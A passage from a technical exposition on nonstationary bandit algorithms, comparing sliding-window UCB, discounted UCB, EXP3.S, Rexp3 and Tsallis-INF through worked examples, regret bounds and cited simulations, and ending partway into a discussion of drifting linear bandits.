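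JUMP shows how each method limits drift bias. Suppose arm A's mean falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and an algorithm plays A in every round before and after the fall. The table gives the drift bias in the estimate of A's mean under each method.

| Rounds since the fall | All rewards, equal weight | γ = 0.9975 | Window of 607 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
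| 607 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

With a window or a discount factor, the bias depends only on the memory length, so a long good period no longer causes a long recovery.

### Repairing the UCB1 proof

The UCB1 proof fails when the means move because the confidence interval surrounds an average of past means. Garivier and Moulines repair it by setting aside the rounds in which the window contains a change. With ξ = 2, so that the numbers match UCB1's, the proof runs as follows for a worse arm whose smallest gap is Δ:

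1. For τ rounds after each breakpoint, the window may contain stale samples. The proof assumes the algorithm plays the worse arm in all of them. With Υ breakpoints, that is at most τΥ plays.
2. In every other round, all the rewards in the window come from the current means, so the drift bias is exactly zero. The stationary argument applies again, so the algorithm plays the worse arm only because of a bad estimate or because that arm's bonus is more than half the gap.
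3. The bonus is more than half the gap only while the arm has fewer than 8 ln τ / Δ² plays in the window. UCB1 passes this threshold once, but a sliding window keeps losing old plays, so the algorithm has to make them again. Cut the horizon into blocks of τ rounds. Within a block, all the plays made below the threshold fit into one window, so there are fewer than 8 ln τ / Δ² of them. Over the horizon they add up to about (T/τ) × 8 ln τ / Δ².
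4. The chance of a bad estimate no longer shrinks with time, because the bonus contains ln τ and not ln t. In each round it is at most of order ln τ / τ, which adds another term of order T ln τ / τ over the horizon.

Apart from a small ln² τ term, the number of plays of the worse arm is therefore at most

C × T ln τ / τ + τΥ,

where C depends on the gap. Lengthening the window reduces the cost of relearning but increases the cost of each change. The two terms are about equal when τ is proportional to √(T ln T / Υ), and both are then of order √(ΥT ln T). For a fixed gap and a fixed number of breakpoints, this is within a factor of √(ln T) of the √T limit that applies to every algorithm.

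If the number of breakpoints is proportional to the horizon, Υ = rT, the best window has a fixed length and the regret bound is of order T√(r ln(1/r)). This bound is linear in T, but no algorithm can avoid linear regret when rewards keep changing at a constant rate.

### How long the window should be in JUMP

Garivier and Moulines suggest τ = 2√(T ln T / Υ) for rewards between 0 and 1, which is 607 rounds in JUMP. Their bound is uninformative at that length because, with a gap of 0.2, the threshold in step 3 is about 1,280 plays, more than twice the window. The next table gives the noiseless play counts, which are more informative, using UCB1's bonus with the logarithm capped at ln τ. It also shows how much the window hurts performance if A stays at 0.7 throughout.

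| Window (rounds) | Regret if A stays at 0.7 | Regret in JUMP |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 490 | 490 |
| 607 | 330 | 340 |
| 2,000 | 180 | 270 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 340 |
| 10,000 (UCB1) | 62 | 660 |

With a window of 200, the algorithm loses very little reward while recovering from the jump, but it plays the worse arm in a quarter of all rounds because it never has enough data to rule that arm out. The best window in the table is longer than the recommended one because the proof overstates the loss from a change. The proof assumes the algorithm could play the worse arm in all τ rounds after the breakpoint, but with a window of 2,000 it plays A in only about 525 of the 2,000 rounds after A falls.

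Every window in the table beats UCB1 in JUMP but does worse than UCB1 when nothing changes. Choosing a good window requires knowing roughly how many changes to expect. Algorithms that work without this estimate came later.

### Why discounting leaves some bias

Under discounting, old rewards never leave the average completely, so the drift bias never reaches zero after a breakpoint. Garivier and Moulines show that this bias falls below half the bonus. The discounted index includes a factor of 2 so that half the bonus allows for noise and the other half for bias.

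Let W be the total weight of the rewards from before the breakpoint. With rewards between 0 and 1, an arm's bias is at most W/N, because old rewards make up at most that share of the average. The bias is also at most 1, so it is at most √(W/N). D rounds after the breakpoint, W is at most γᴰ/(1 − γ), which falls below ξ ln n once D is large enough. From then on the bias is at most √(ξ ln n / N), which is half the bonus.

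This works even for an arm that the algorithm hasn't played since the breakpoint. The arm's estimated mean is still out of date, but its N has become so small that the bonus is at least as large as the error.

With two arms and γ = 0.9975, the proof counts about 2,800 rounds after each breakpoint, or seven times the memory length, as lost. With γ tuned, the bound on the number of plays is of order √(ΥT) ln T, a factor of √(ln T) worse than the sliding window's.

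### EXP3.S: tracking changes without confidence intervals

An older algorithm tracks changes without estimating any mean. It comes from the *adversarial* bandit setting, where the rewards may be any sequence of numbers, as if an opponent had chosen them to make the algorithm do badly. There are no fixed distributions, so an average of past rewards may not help predict the next one, and confidence intervals have no meaning.

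The basic algorithm is Exp3. It gives every arm a weight, initially 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Choose an arm at random. With probability 1 − ε, choose in proportion to the weights, and otherwise choose uniformly.
2. Divide the reward by the probability p with which the algorithm chose that arm. An arm chosen one time in ten has each reward counted tenfold, so on average every arm gets the credit it would have earned if played in every round.
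3. Multiply the arm's weight by exp(ε × reward / (pK)).

Exp3 has low regret compared with the best single arm, but it can be slow to adapt after a change. Its weights depend on the whole history, so after a long period one arm's weight may exceed another's by a very large factor.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire fixed this in 2002 with EXP3.S. After each round, EXP3.S also adds a tiny fraction of the total weight, of order 1/(KT), to every arm's weight. No arm's share can then fall much below that fraction. An arm that becomes the best has to make up a factor of about KT, however badly it did before, and exponential growth makes up that factor in a time that depends only on ln(KT). As Garivier and Moulines quote it, the regret of EXP3.S with Υ breakpoints is at most

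2√(e − 1) × √(KT(Υ ln(KT) + e)).

The bound does not depend on the gap between the arms, so it holds whether they are nearly equal or far apart. If JUMP lasts a million rounds, the bound guarantees a regret below 25,000, compared with 86,400 for UCB1 without noise. The drawbacks are that the user must know Υ to set ε and that the algorithm explores at random for the whole horizon.

### The 2008 simulations

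Garivier and Moulines ran discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB and EXP3.S in the two simulations where UCB1 did badly. In the three-arm problem with 10,000 rounds and two breakpoints, they used a discount factor of γ = 0.9975 and a window of about 1,200 rounds.

Discounted UCB did almost as well as sliding-window UCB in both problems. EXP3.S wasted much more time than either after the breakpoints. In the problem where one mean moves in smooth cycles, EXP3.S followed the cycles less closely and had larger regret.

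The comparison with UCB1 favours the forgetting algorithms, because Garivier and Moulines tuned them to be roughly optimal for the horizon and the number of breakpoints. The comparison with EXP3.S is more even, since they also gave EXP3.S the correct number of breakpoints. The bound for EXP3.S grows with T at the same rate as the sliding window's, so the difference in the simulations comes from constants and random exploration, which the rates do not show.

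### Gradual drift

The sliding-window proof gives no useful bound for DRIFT, because every round after the first is a breakpoint and the proof counts them all as lost. A window still reduces the drift bias, though. If an algorithm plays A in every round, the bias is only 0.012 with a window of 607 but grows to 0.2 with the full history. A proof for gradual drift has to allow for a small bias, and it can do so by using the variation budget V, which limits the total movement of the means.

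Besbes and colleagues first establish the best that any algorithm can do. They cut the horizon into batches of L rounds. In each batch, one arm drawn at random has a mean of 1/2 + ε and the others have 1/2. The argument has three parts:

1. Moving to a new good arm uses up at most ε of the budget. There are about T/L batches, so ε can be as large as VL/T.
2. An algorithm can play each arm about L/K times in a batch, which reveals its mean to within about √(K/L). If ε is no larger than that, the algorithm can't reliably find the good arm before the batch ends. What it learned in earlier batches doesn't help, because each draw is independent.
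3. The two conditions meet when L is about K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3). The algorithm misses the good arm in a constant fraction of the rounds and loses ε each time, so its regret is at least a constant times εT, or

   (1/8) (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With two arms, T = 10,000 rounds and a budget of V = 0.5, the batches have 929 rounds, the gap is 0.046 and the minimum regret is 58. With a constant budget, the number of batches grows like T^(1/3), which is why the rate is worse than the √T possible with a fixed number of breakpoints. If V grows in proportion to T, regret has to be linear in T.

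### Scheduled restarts

Besbes and colleagues match this limit, up to a factor that depends only on K, with an algorithm called Rexp3. It runs Exp3 for a fixed number of rounds, discards all the weights, and starts again. The timing of the restarts doesn't depend on the rewards.

The proof adds up two losses in each batch of L rounds. The first comes from using a single arm throughout the batch. If the means move by a total of v during the batch, the arm with the highest total reward is never more than 2v below the best arm in any round. If it were further behind some arm even once, that arm would have been better in every round, since neither mean can move by more than v, and would have had the higher total. This loss is therefore at most 2vL per batch, or 2VL over the horizon. The second loss is Exp3's regret compared with that single arm, which is at most of order √(LK ln K) per batch,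 or T√(K ln K / L) over the horizon.

A restart length of (K ln K)^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) balances the two and gives regret of order (VK ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). In DRIFT, this length is 954 rounds, during which A's mean moves by only 0.038. The bound's constant is about 12, so the guarantee is uninformative at 10,000 rounds. With a budget of 0.5, the bound drops below UCB1's limiting regret of 0.05T only after about ten million rounds.

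Besbes and colleagues simulated Rexp3 on two arms whose means followed opposite sine waves, with a variation budget of 3 and horizons between 3,000 and 40,000 rounds, averaging 20,000 runs per setting. Regret grew like T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew like √T, the estimated exponent was 0.92, higher than the predicted 0.83, so the predicted rate is only a rough guide on these horizons.

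UCB can reach the same limit. In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) start from MOSS, a version of UCB whose bonus drops to zero once an arm has had more than its equal share of the plays. They restart it every K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, or run it on a sliding window of that length, and prove that both versions have regret of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), with no logarithmic factor. As with Rexp3, the bias is limited because no arm's mean can change within a window by more than the variation in that window.

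Discounted UCB can also be tuned to the variation budget, but its regret bound then has an extra factor of ln T. Discounting never removes old rewards entirely, and their total weight becomes small enough for the proof only after about ln T memory lengths. The means can drift throughout that period, which produces the extra factor.

In DRIFT, sliding-window UCB improves only modestly on UCB1 over 10,000 rounds. Without noise, with UCB1's bonus and a window of about 1,000 rounds, its regret is about 210, compared with 290 for UCB1. If the same drift takes a million rounds, the matching window is about 23,000 rounds and the regret is about 5,000, compared with about 39,000 for UCB1. The total variation is still 0.4, so the sliding-window regret grows more slowly than T.

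### No window avoids the cost of forgetting

With at most one breakpoint, EXP3.S has regret of about √T, apart from logarithms, on every problem. Sliding-window UCB can't match this with any choice of window. Mendelson and Tadmor prove, in the current version of their paper, that for every window τ between K and T there is a problem with at most one breakpoint on which its regret is at least

(1/20) × min(T, (K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3)).

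The argument uses two problems, one where short windows do badly and one where long windows do. In the first, the means are fixed. With K arms and a window of τ rounds, arm 1 always gives a small reward Δ of about 1.5√(2(K − 1) ln τ / τ), and the other arms always give 0. If there are two arms and arm 2 accounts for less than 15% of the plays in a full window, its bonus is more than 2.58√(2 ln τ / τ), while arm 1's is less than 1.09√(2 ln τ / τ). The difference exceeds Δ, so the algorithm plays arm 2.

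The algorithm can therefore play arm 1 only when at least 15% of the plays in the window went to arm 2. Each play of arm 2 leaves the window after τ rounds, so the algorithm has to keep playing arm 2. A counting argument shows that at least 3/23 (about 13%) of the rounds after the first window go to the worse arm. The regret is of order T√(K ln τ / τ), which is small only if τ is large.

Long windows do badly on a shorter version of the problem that locks UCB onto the wrong arm. Rewards are zero until the algorithm has played each arm about 2.75 ln τ times, and the wrong arms then give at most 0.86. The algorithm stays locked as long as the old zeros remain in the window, and none of them leaves before round τ + 1, so the regret is at least τ/42.

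The two lower bounds cross when τ is of order (K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and no window can guarantee regret below that order. Russac and colleagues derived an upper bound in 2021 that depends on τ and T in the same way for a single breakpoint, so T^(2/3) is the right rate for this algorithm.

Garivier and Moulines' bound of order √(T ln T) is still correct because it is for a fixed gap Δ. The constant C in their bound contains 1/Δ², so the regret from relearning is of order T ln τ / (Δτ). A window τ of order √(T ln T) keeps this small if Δ doesn't change as T grows. Mendelson and Tadmor instead choose the gap after the window, and it shrinks as the window grows. Substituting their Δ gives T√(ln τ / τ), which is their lower bound. With the window that Garivier and Moulines recommend, this is of order T^(3/4) (ln T)^(1/4).

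A user who knows that the arms differ by at least 0.1, for example, can rely on the fixed-gap bound. Otherwise, only the weaker guarantee applies. The difference between the two rates takes a very long time to matter, though. With two arms, the lower bound for sliding-window UCB exceeds the upper bound for EXP3.S only after more than a trillion rounds. Both bounds are loose, so the real crossover may come sooner.

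### The cost of restarts

The first version of Mendelson and Tadmor's paper similarly shows that any algorithm that restarts d times at regular intervals has a regret of at least (1/20)√(KdT) on some problem with fixed means. The proof uses a known lower bound: over L rounds, every algorithm has a regret of at least √(KL)/20 on some problem with fixed means. An algorithm that restarts treats each block of T/d rounds as a new problem, so the same means are equally hard in every block, and the regret over d blocks adds up to at least √(KdT)/20. This is √d times the lower bound for an algorithm that never restarts.

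Restarts limit the damage from a change because the algorithm discards its old data at the start of each block. With explore-then-commit, epsilon-greedy and UCB, a single breakpoint can still lead to poor choices for a constant fraction of one block, which adds regret of order T/d. If the number of restarts stays fixed as the horizon grows, the worst-case regret is therefore linear.

The number of restarts, d, can also grow with T. The losses of order T/d and √(dT) balance when d is about T^(1/3), which makes both of order T^(2/3). Scheduled restarts thus have the same limit as the best sliding window, because both methods discard good data in stable periods. EXP3.S instead keeps its weights and only stops them from becoming too small.

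### A comparison on recorded data

Chen (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, tested the forgetting rules in two simulators that draw rewards from real records. One has nine arms, each a group of film viewers, and the reward is a star rating from 1 to 5. The other has 80 arms, each an item from an online fashion shop, and the reward is 1 if a visitor clicked on the item.

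In each simulator, Chen left the means fixed, swapped the two best arms with the two worst at four points, or made the same swap gradually in two periods of 10,000 rounds. Every run lasted 100,000 rounds. Chen also tested a combined algorithm that computes a discounted index and a sliding-window index for each arm and uses the larger.

| Average regret | Ratings, fixed | Ratings, abrupt | Ratings, gradual | Clicks, fixed | Clicks, abrupt | Clicks, gradual |
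|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 4,718 | 5,763 | 5,612 | 2,175 | 2,180 | 2,177 |
| Discounted UCB | 5,289 | 6,377 | 6,126 | 2,183 | 2,189 | 2,185 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 1,525 | 4,299 | 2,473 | 2,157 | 1,772 | 1,970 |
| Larger of the two indices | 2,105 | 2,511 | 3,187 | 2,183 | 1,991 | 2,120 |

In all six cases, sliding-window UCB had lower regret than UCB1 and discounted UCB had higher regret. Chen attributes discounted UCB's higher regret to the discount factor, which keeps the bonus from shrinking to zero and so forces the algorithm to keep exploring. Any fixed discount factor has this effect, but so does a fixed window over the last τ rounds.

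Chen's window instead keeps the most recent rewards of each arm separately, however old they are, so a neglected arm doesn't lose its data and the algorithm has less to relearn. However, a neglected arm's rewards can be arbitrarily stale, and the bounds for sliding-window UCB don't cover this version.

The results are weak evidence against discounting. Chen ran each setting only three times, and the differences between discounted UCB and UCB1 are about as large as the variation between runs. Chen also didn't report or tune the discount factor. The number of arms also matters. In the click simulator with four changes, the tuning rule from 2008 would give a memory of about 630 rounds, or roughly eight plays for each of the 80 arms. Clicks are so rare that eight plays give almost no information about an arm.

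The most surprising result is that the window cut regret by two-thirds on the ratings when the means were fixed, where forgetting has no advantage. Something else in the implementation, such as the amount of exploration, probably accounts for part of the difference. In the changing environments, Chen set the window's length from the horizon and the true number of changes, information a real user would lack, and describes the results as a likely upper limit on how well the algorithm can do.

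## When all arms move together and the best arm stays the same

In JUMP and DRIFT, the best arm changes halfway. UCB1 can also have linear regret when all the means rise and fall together, so that the best arm and every gap stay the same. *Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means* (Zierahn, Koolen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online platform whose users are more active at weekends, whichever version of the site they see. With constant gaps, static and dynamic regret are equal, and each worse arm loses the same amount every time it is played.

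### An average depends on when the algorithm played the arm

Suppose arm A's mean reward is always 0.1 higher than arm B's. In 1,000 good rounds the means are 0.8 and 0.7, and in 1,000 bad rounds they are 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose also that an algorithm happens to play B more often in the good rounds and A more often in the bad ones.

| | Good rounds | Bad rounds | Empirical mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 200 plays at 0.8 | 800 plays at 0.4 | 0.48 |
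| Arm B | 800 plays at 0.7 | 200 plays at 0.3 | 0.62 |

B's average is 0.14 higher, although A is better in every round. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Drift bias misleads UCB1 only if it differs between the arms. When the arms move together, their biases are equal if the algorithm played both arms at the same times. In this example, if the bad rounds came last, A's bias is 0.08 and B's is 0.32.

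*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing case in which a bandit algorithm produced this pattern. A marketer tested a new message, B, against the current message, A, and the algorithm shifted its traffic to A. When the marketer later compared the messages day by day, B had the higher average on most days. Sending so little traffic to B also made the mistake harder to correct.

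### How UCB1 locks itself onto the worse arm

UCB1 can create this imbalance on its own. Suppose A has a mean of 0.5 and B a mean of 0.3 for about the first 5,000 rounds, and both means then rise by 0.4 and stay there. Again ignoring noise, the play counts depend only on the gap, so by round 5,000 UCB1 has played A 4,748 times and B 252 times, as in JUMP. At that point both indices are about 0.56, and UCB1 tries B about once every 60 rounds.

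The outcome depends on which arm UCB1 plays in the first round after the rise. If it plays A, the reward of 0.9 raises A's index, and UCB1 stays with A and incurs no further regret. If it plays B, the reward of 0.7 is far above B's average of 0.3, so B's index rises and UCB1 plays B again. After 5,000 rounds of playing B, B's empirical mean is 0.68 and A's is still 0.50. The total regret in this case is about 1,050, of which 1,000 comes after the rise.

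A's index can grow only as ln t grows, and it would take more than 10⁴¹ rounds to reach 0.7. Mendelson and Tadmor's lock-in works the same way, except that in their case the gaps change at the breakpoint.

A single rise at a random time near round 5,000 has only about a 1 in 60 chance of happening while UCB1 is playing B. On a platform with regular cycles, though, rewards rise many times, so there are many such chances. Even if both means later dropped back to their old values, UCB1 would need about 4,000 more plays of B before it returned to A.

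### Alternating the arms or exploring in blocks

Explore-then-commit does much better here if it alternates between the arms. With m = 500, it commits to A and has a regret of 100, whether the rise comes during exploration or after it. A rise during exploration raises both averages almost equally. At worst, one arm gets one more play than the other after the rise, which changes the difference between the averages by 0.4/500, or 0.0008. Committing is also safe because the best arm never changes.

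With random rewards, the average means of the two arms still differ by exactly the gap Δ, as long as the shared movement is the same for both plays in each pair. Hoeffding's inequality allows rewards to have different means, so the probability of a wrong choice has the same bound as with fixed means, exp(−mΔ²).

However, the definition of explore-then-commit sets the number of plays but not their order. Suppose the algorithm plays A for 500 rounds and then B for 500 rounds, and both means rise by 0.4 after round 500. A's observed average is 0.5 and B's is 0.7, so the algorithm commits to B. It loses 0.2 in each of 9,500 rounds, for a regret of 1,900.

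Strict alternation can also hide the gap between the arms. If A is always played in odd rounds and both means are 0.2 higher in even rounds, the two arms produce the same average even though A is 0.2 better. Zierahn and colleagues point out that an opponent can do this to any deterministic rule by choosing the shift that cancels the gap of the arm about to be played. Tossing a coin to decide which arm goes first in each pair removes the problem, provided the shifts don't depend on the coin.

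### An experiment with ten million rounds

Zimmert and Seldin (2021), in *Tsallis-INF*, tested shared movements that go on indefinitely. Losses ranged from 0 to 1, with lower being better. The best arm's mean loss alternated between 0 and 1 − D, while every other arm's alternated between D and 1, so the gap was always D. Each phase lasted 1.6 times as long as the one before. It therefore made up about three-eighths of all rounds by the time it ended, and a full-history average never settled. They varied D and the number of arms, ran up to 10⁷ rounds and repeated each experiment 100 times.

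UCB1 and *Thompson sampling* had almost linear regret. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws one random value from each, and plays the arm with the largest draw. Its distributions narrow around the empirical means, so it has the same problem as UCB1 when those means come from different times. The other algorithms, including Exp3, were almost unaffected.

The lock-in example suggests why UCB1 did so badly. Whenever conditions improve, the arm it happens to be playing gets rewards far above its average, so UCB1 is unlikely to switch until conditions worsen.

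Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, *Tsallis-INF*, had logarithmic regret. Its robustness added little regret when the means were fixed. In those experiments, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, the better of two versions of Tsallis-INF came close, and UCB1 had far more regret than either.

### Why weighting by the probability of play works

Tsallis-INF, like Exp3, divides each result by the probability with which it chose the arm. To see how this handles a shared movement, suppose the algorithm in the first example played A with probability 0.2 in good rounds and 0.8 in bad rounds, and B otherwise. The weighted totals are then, on average:

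- For A, 200 × 0.8 / 0.2 + 800 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 800 + 400 = 1,200.
- For B, 800 × 0.7 / 0.8 + 200 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 700 + 300 = 1,000.

Dividing these totals by 2,000 rounds gives 0.6 and 0.5, so A is ahead by the true gap of 0.1. The 200 plays of A in good rounds represent all 1,000 good rounds. Every arm's total therefore includes good and bad times in the same proportions, and the shared movement cancels.

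Tsallis-INF turns the weighted loss totals into probabilities. If an arm's total after t rounds exceeds the best arm's by a large amount S, the algorithm plays that arm with probability roughly t/(4S²). If the gap between the arms' means stays at Δ, S is about Δt however the means move together. Ignoring noise in the totals, the probability is then about 1/(4Δ²t). Summing over T rounds gives about (ln T)/(4Δ²) plays of the worse arm, so the regret grows like ln T.

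Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, prove a regret bound for Tsallis-INF that includes the noise. For two arms with a gap of 0.2 and 10 million rounds, the bound is about 1,030. UCB1 would lose that much in about 5,000 rounds of playing only the worse arm. The proof assumes that only one arm is best, but Zimmert and Seldin found that ties did no harm in their experiments with fixed means.

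Weighting makes the totals of rarely played arms noisy, because an arm played with probability 0.02 has each loss counted fifty times. Tsallis-INF reduces this noise by subtracting 0.5 from a loss before dividing by the probability, then adding it back. UCB1 can't use weighting without some added randomness, since it plays each arm with probability 0 or 1.

Zierahn and colleagues give an algorithm that uses weighted rewards to find the best arm with a chosen error probability, then stops. It needs on the order of K(σ² + U²)/Δ² rounds, times a logarithm of the inverse error probability, where σ² measures the noise in the rewards, U is the largest size the means can reach and Δ is the smallest gap. The U² appears because the shared movements are unobserved and act as extra noise. Zierahn and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this term.

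In a test with four arms, gaps of 0.05 to 0.1 and a 10% error allowance, the algorithm took about 29,000 rounds on average when the means shifted. Track-and-Stop, a leading algorithm for fixed means, took about 4,000 rounds on the same gaps without shifts. If the gaps change but the same arm is always best, the guarantee against a wrong answer still holds, though the algorithm may take longer to stop.

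### A week-long test in which correcting for the day is not enough

An experimenter who knows what moves the means can try to correct for it. Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, simulated an online shop that tests prices for a week and then uses one of them in later weeks. The test has 700 customers, 100 per day, and demand depends on the day of the week. In this simulation, the gaps between prices also vary from day to day, so the best price is the one with the highest average over the seven days.

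Playing the arms in rotation identified a nearly optimal price by the end of the week. Standard Thompson sampling, which does not account for the day, failed to do so, as did a version of UCB that estimates each arm's mean for each day, averages the estimates over the week and adds a bonus for the remaining uncertainty. When Qin and Russo mixed the days together at random, every algorithm succeeded.

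Some algorithms failed because they had collected the wrong data. Every algorithm chose its final price with the same rule, which corrected for the day, so that choice wasn't the problem. The corrected UCB often played a single arm for a whole day and so learned nothing about how the others performed that day.

Qin and Russo prove that this can happen with two arms, two days and no noise in the rewards. The algorithm starts with a normal distribution for each arm's mean on each day, centred on 0 with variance 1 for arm A and 3 for arm B. The goal is to find the arm with the higher two-day average.

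1. B's two-day average has a standard deviation of 1.22, compared with 0.71 for A, so B has the larger index and the algorithm plays it first.
2. This play reveals B's mean for day one exactly. In half of all cases it is above 0, which raises B's estimated two-day average above A's.
3. B's mean for day two is still unknown, so its two-day average still has a standard deviation of 0.87. This is above A's 0.71, and B keeps the larger index whatever multiple of the standard deviation the algorithm uses as its bonus.
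4. More plays of B on day one reveal nothing new, so its index doesn't fall. The algorithm plays B for the rest of the day.
5. On day two, it can no longer find out how A would have done on day one.

Even if the algorithm learned the other three means perfectly, not knowing the fourth would lead to some wrong choices. The resulting loss averages at least about 0.018 per later customer, and having more customers per day does not reduce it.

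In ordinary bandit problems, playing the arm with the largest bonus soon shrinks that bonus. Here, part of the uncertainty can't shrink until the next day, so the corrected UCB can keep playing the same arm all day. Thompson sampling with the same correction for the day avoids this because it plays each arm with the probability that the arm is best over the whole week. On day one either arm could still be best, so it plays both. In the simulation it found a nearly optimal price with less regret during the week than rotation. Qin and Russo think that adding randomness to the corrected UCB, or making it keep sampling every arm with a high index, would probably stop it from getting stuck on one arm.

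### Which arm should be the benchmark?

When the gaps between arms are constant, the same arm has the best average, is best in every round and is the best one to use after the experiment. Once the ranking changes, these may be different arms, and an algorithm can do well by one measure and badly by another.

In the price test, a dynamic benchmark would charge the best price for each day of the week. Qin and Russo argue that a shop may prefer a single price because charging customers different prices may be illegal or seem unfair, as Amazon found when it tested the idea in 2000, and because customers may change their behaviour to avoid the higher prices. If so, the fairest comparison is with the best single price.

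An arm's average during an experiment is a good guide to its future rewards only if the future resembles the experiment as a whole. Qin and Russo defend this assumption for tests lasting a couple of weeks, when the changes are daily or weekly cycles or affect all arms equally. The assumption fails in JUMP. Both arms average 0.5 over the 10,000 rounds, but if the latest means persist, B will earn 0.5 per round and A only 0.3.

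Low regret during the experiment also doesn't guarantee that the empirical means identify the best arm. In JUMP, UCB1 earns more than either fixed arm, but A finishes with the higher empirical mean. Someone who used those means to choose an arm for the future would choose the wrong one.

### Does dynamic regret depend on how one describes the rewards?

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, argue that dynamic regret can depend on an arbitrary choice of how to describe the bandit. In their example, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Arm 2's mean is redrawn each round as 0 or 1 with equal probability.

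A player who knows the current means would choose arm 2 when its mean is 1 and arm 1 otherwise, earning 0.9 per round on average. But arm 2's rewards are fair coin tosses, so we can equally well say its mean is always 0.5. Under that description, arm 1 is always the best arm, and the benchmark is 0.8 per round.

The two descriptions give identical rewards, so no one could distinguish them by experiment. Always playing arm 1 is the best any algorithm can do, but its dynamic regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 under one description and 0 under the other.

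Liu and colleagues also consider a version in which arm 2's mean is redrawn with probability q in each round. The dynamic benchmark is 0.9 per round for every q, even when q is close to 1 and tracking the mean is nearly impossible. They show that trying to track it can be harmful. Several versions of Thompson sampling designed for changing means play arm 2 with probability at least q/2, and so lose at least 0.15 per round when q = 1.

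Their alternative is a benchmark player who sees the past rewards of all arms and picks the arm with the highest expected next reward. In the example, this player can infer arm 2's latest mean from its latest reward, and so earns 0.9 − q/4 per round if q is at most 0.4, and 0.8 if q is larger. The benchmark thus falls to what is achievable as past rewards become less informative.

A defender of dynamic regret can reply that the ambiguity matters mainly when means change very fast. In Liu and colleagues' original example, arm 2's mean moves by 0.5 per round on average, for a total variation of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. That is far outside the range where a variation budget guarantees sublinear regret. JUMP has a total variation of only 0.4, and no model with fixed means could produce 5,000 rewards averaging 0.7 followed by 5,000 averaging 0.3.

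An upper bound on dynamic regret holds for every valid description of the rewards, so a user can rely on the description that gives the strongest guarantee. For the coin-toss arm, that is the fixed mean of 0.5. The choice of description still matters for algorithms with a window or restarts, because they need tuning to the amount of change, which depends on the description. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for the inference that an algorithm with linear dynamic regret must be performing badly.

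Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, give a more precise way to judge when the dynamic benchmark is reasonable. They bound the dynamic regret of Thompson sampling using the *entropy rate* of the sequence of best arms, which is the average new information needed per round to identify the best arm, given the best arms of earlier rounds. If arm 2's mean is redrawn in every round, the entropy rate is one bit per round and the bound is linear in T. If it is redrawn once in 1,000 rounds on average, the entropy rate is about 0.006 bits per round.

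Liu and colleagues' benchmark also has a practical drawback. Computing the expected next reward requires a probability model of how the rewards evolve, but explore-then-commit and UCB start without one.

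## The faulty bias lemma in drifting linear bandits

The algorithms so far estimate each arm's mean from that arm's own rewards. With thousands of possible adverts or prices, most arms would get few plays or none. *Linear bandits* avoid this by describing each arm with a few numbers and assuming that its mean reward depends linearly on them, so every reward helps estimate the mean of every arm. When rewards drift, though, an outdated reward from one arm can distort the estimate for another. Between 2018 and 2020, several papers relied on a proof that did not account for this.

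### Actions as vectors

In a linear bandit, each action is a vector x, and its mean reward in round t is the inner product x·θₜ, where θₜ is a hidden parameter that all actions share. If θₜ is (0.4, 0.2), the action (1, 0.1) has a mean reward of 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42. Ordinary arms are a special case in which arm A is the vector (1, 0), arm B is (0, 1), and θₜ lists their two means. The available actions may differ from round to round, for example when a website can show each visitor only certain adverts.

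The usual measure of drift is the *path length*, the total distance that the parameter travels:

P = Σₜ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖,

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. In JUMP, θ moves once, from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.5), so P is 0.4, the same as the total variation. The two measures differ slightly when several means move at once. If both arms moved by 0.1 in the same round, the variation would be 0.1 and the path length 0.14.

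Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2018), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, adapted sliding-window UCB to this setting. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. It fits an estimate θ̂ to the last τ rounds by *regularised least squares*. The estimate minimises λ‖θ̂‖² + Σ (xₛ·θ̂ − rₛ)², where xₛ and rₛ are the action and reward of round s. The small penalty λ keeps the estimate stable when the data say little about some direction.
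2. It computes the matrix V = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ, which records how thoroughly the window has explored each direction, and from it the width √(xᵀV⁻¹x) of each action.
3. It plays the action with the largest x·θ̂ + β × width, where β is a constant set by the noise level and the dimension (the number of coordinates).

An ordinary arm played n times in the window has width 1/√(λ + n), so its bonus shrinks as n grows.

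### The lemma and the rate that rested on it

As with a single average, the error of θ̂ splits into noise and drift bias. (The penalty adds a further small term, which the bonus covers.) The drift bias is now a vector, and the lemma limits its length:

‖V⁻¹ Σ xₛxₛᵀ(θₛ − θₜ)‖ ≤ path length inside the window.

If the lemma is true, the regret bound follows quickly. The limit is the same for every action of a given length, so the algorithm doesn't need to know it: adding the same amount to every index changes no decision. The regret in each round is then at most about twice the path length inside the window plus twice the bonus of the chosen action. Each move of the parameter falls inside at most τ windows, so the first part adds up to about τP over the horizon. The bonuses add up to about T/√τ. The two balance at τ = (T/P)^(2/3), which gives regret of order

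T^(2/3) P^(1/3),

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension, as all the rates below do.

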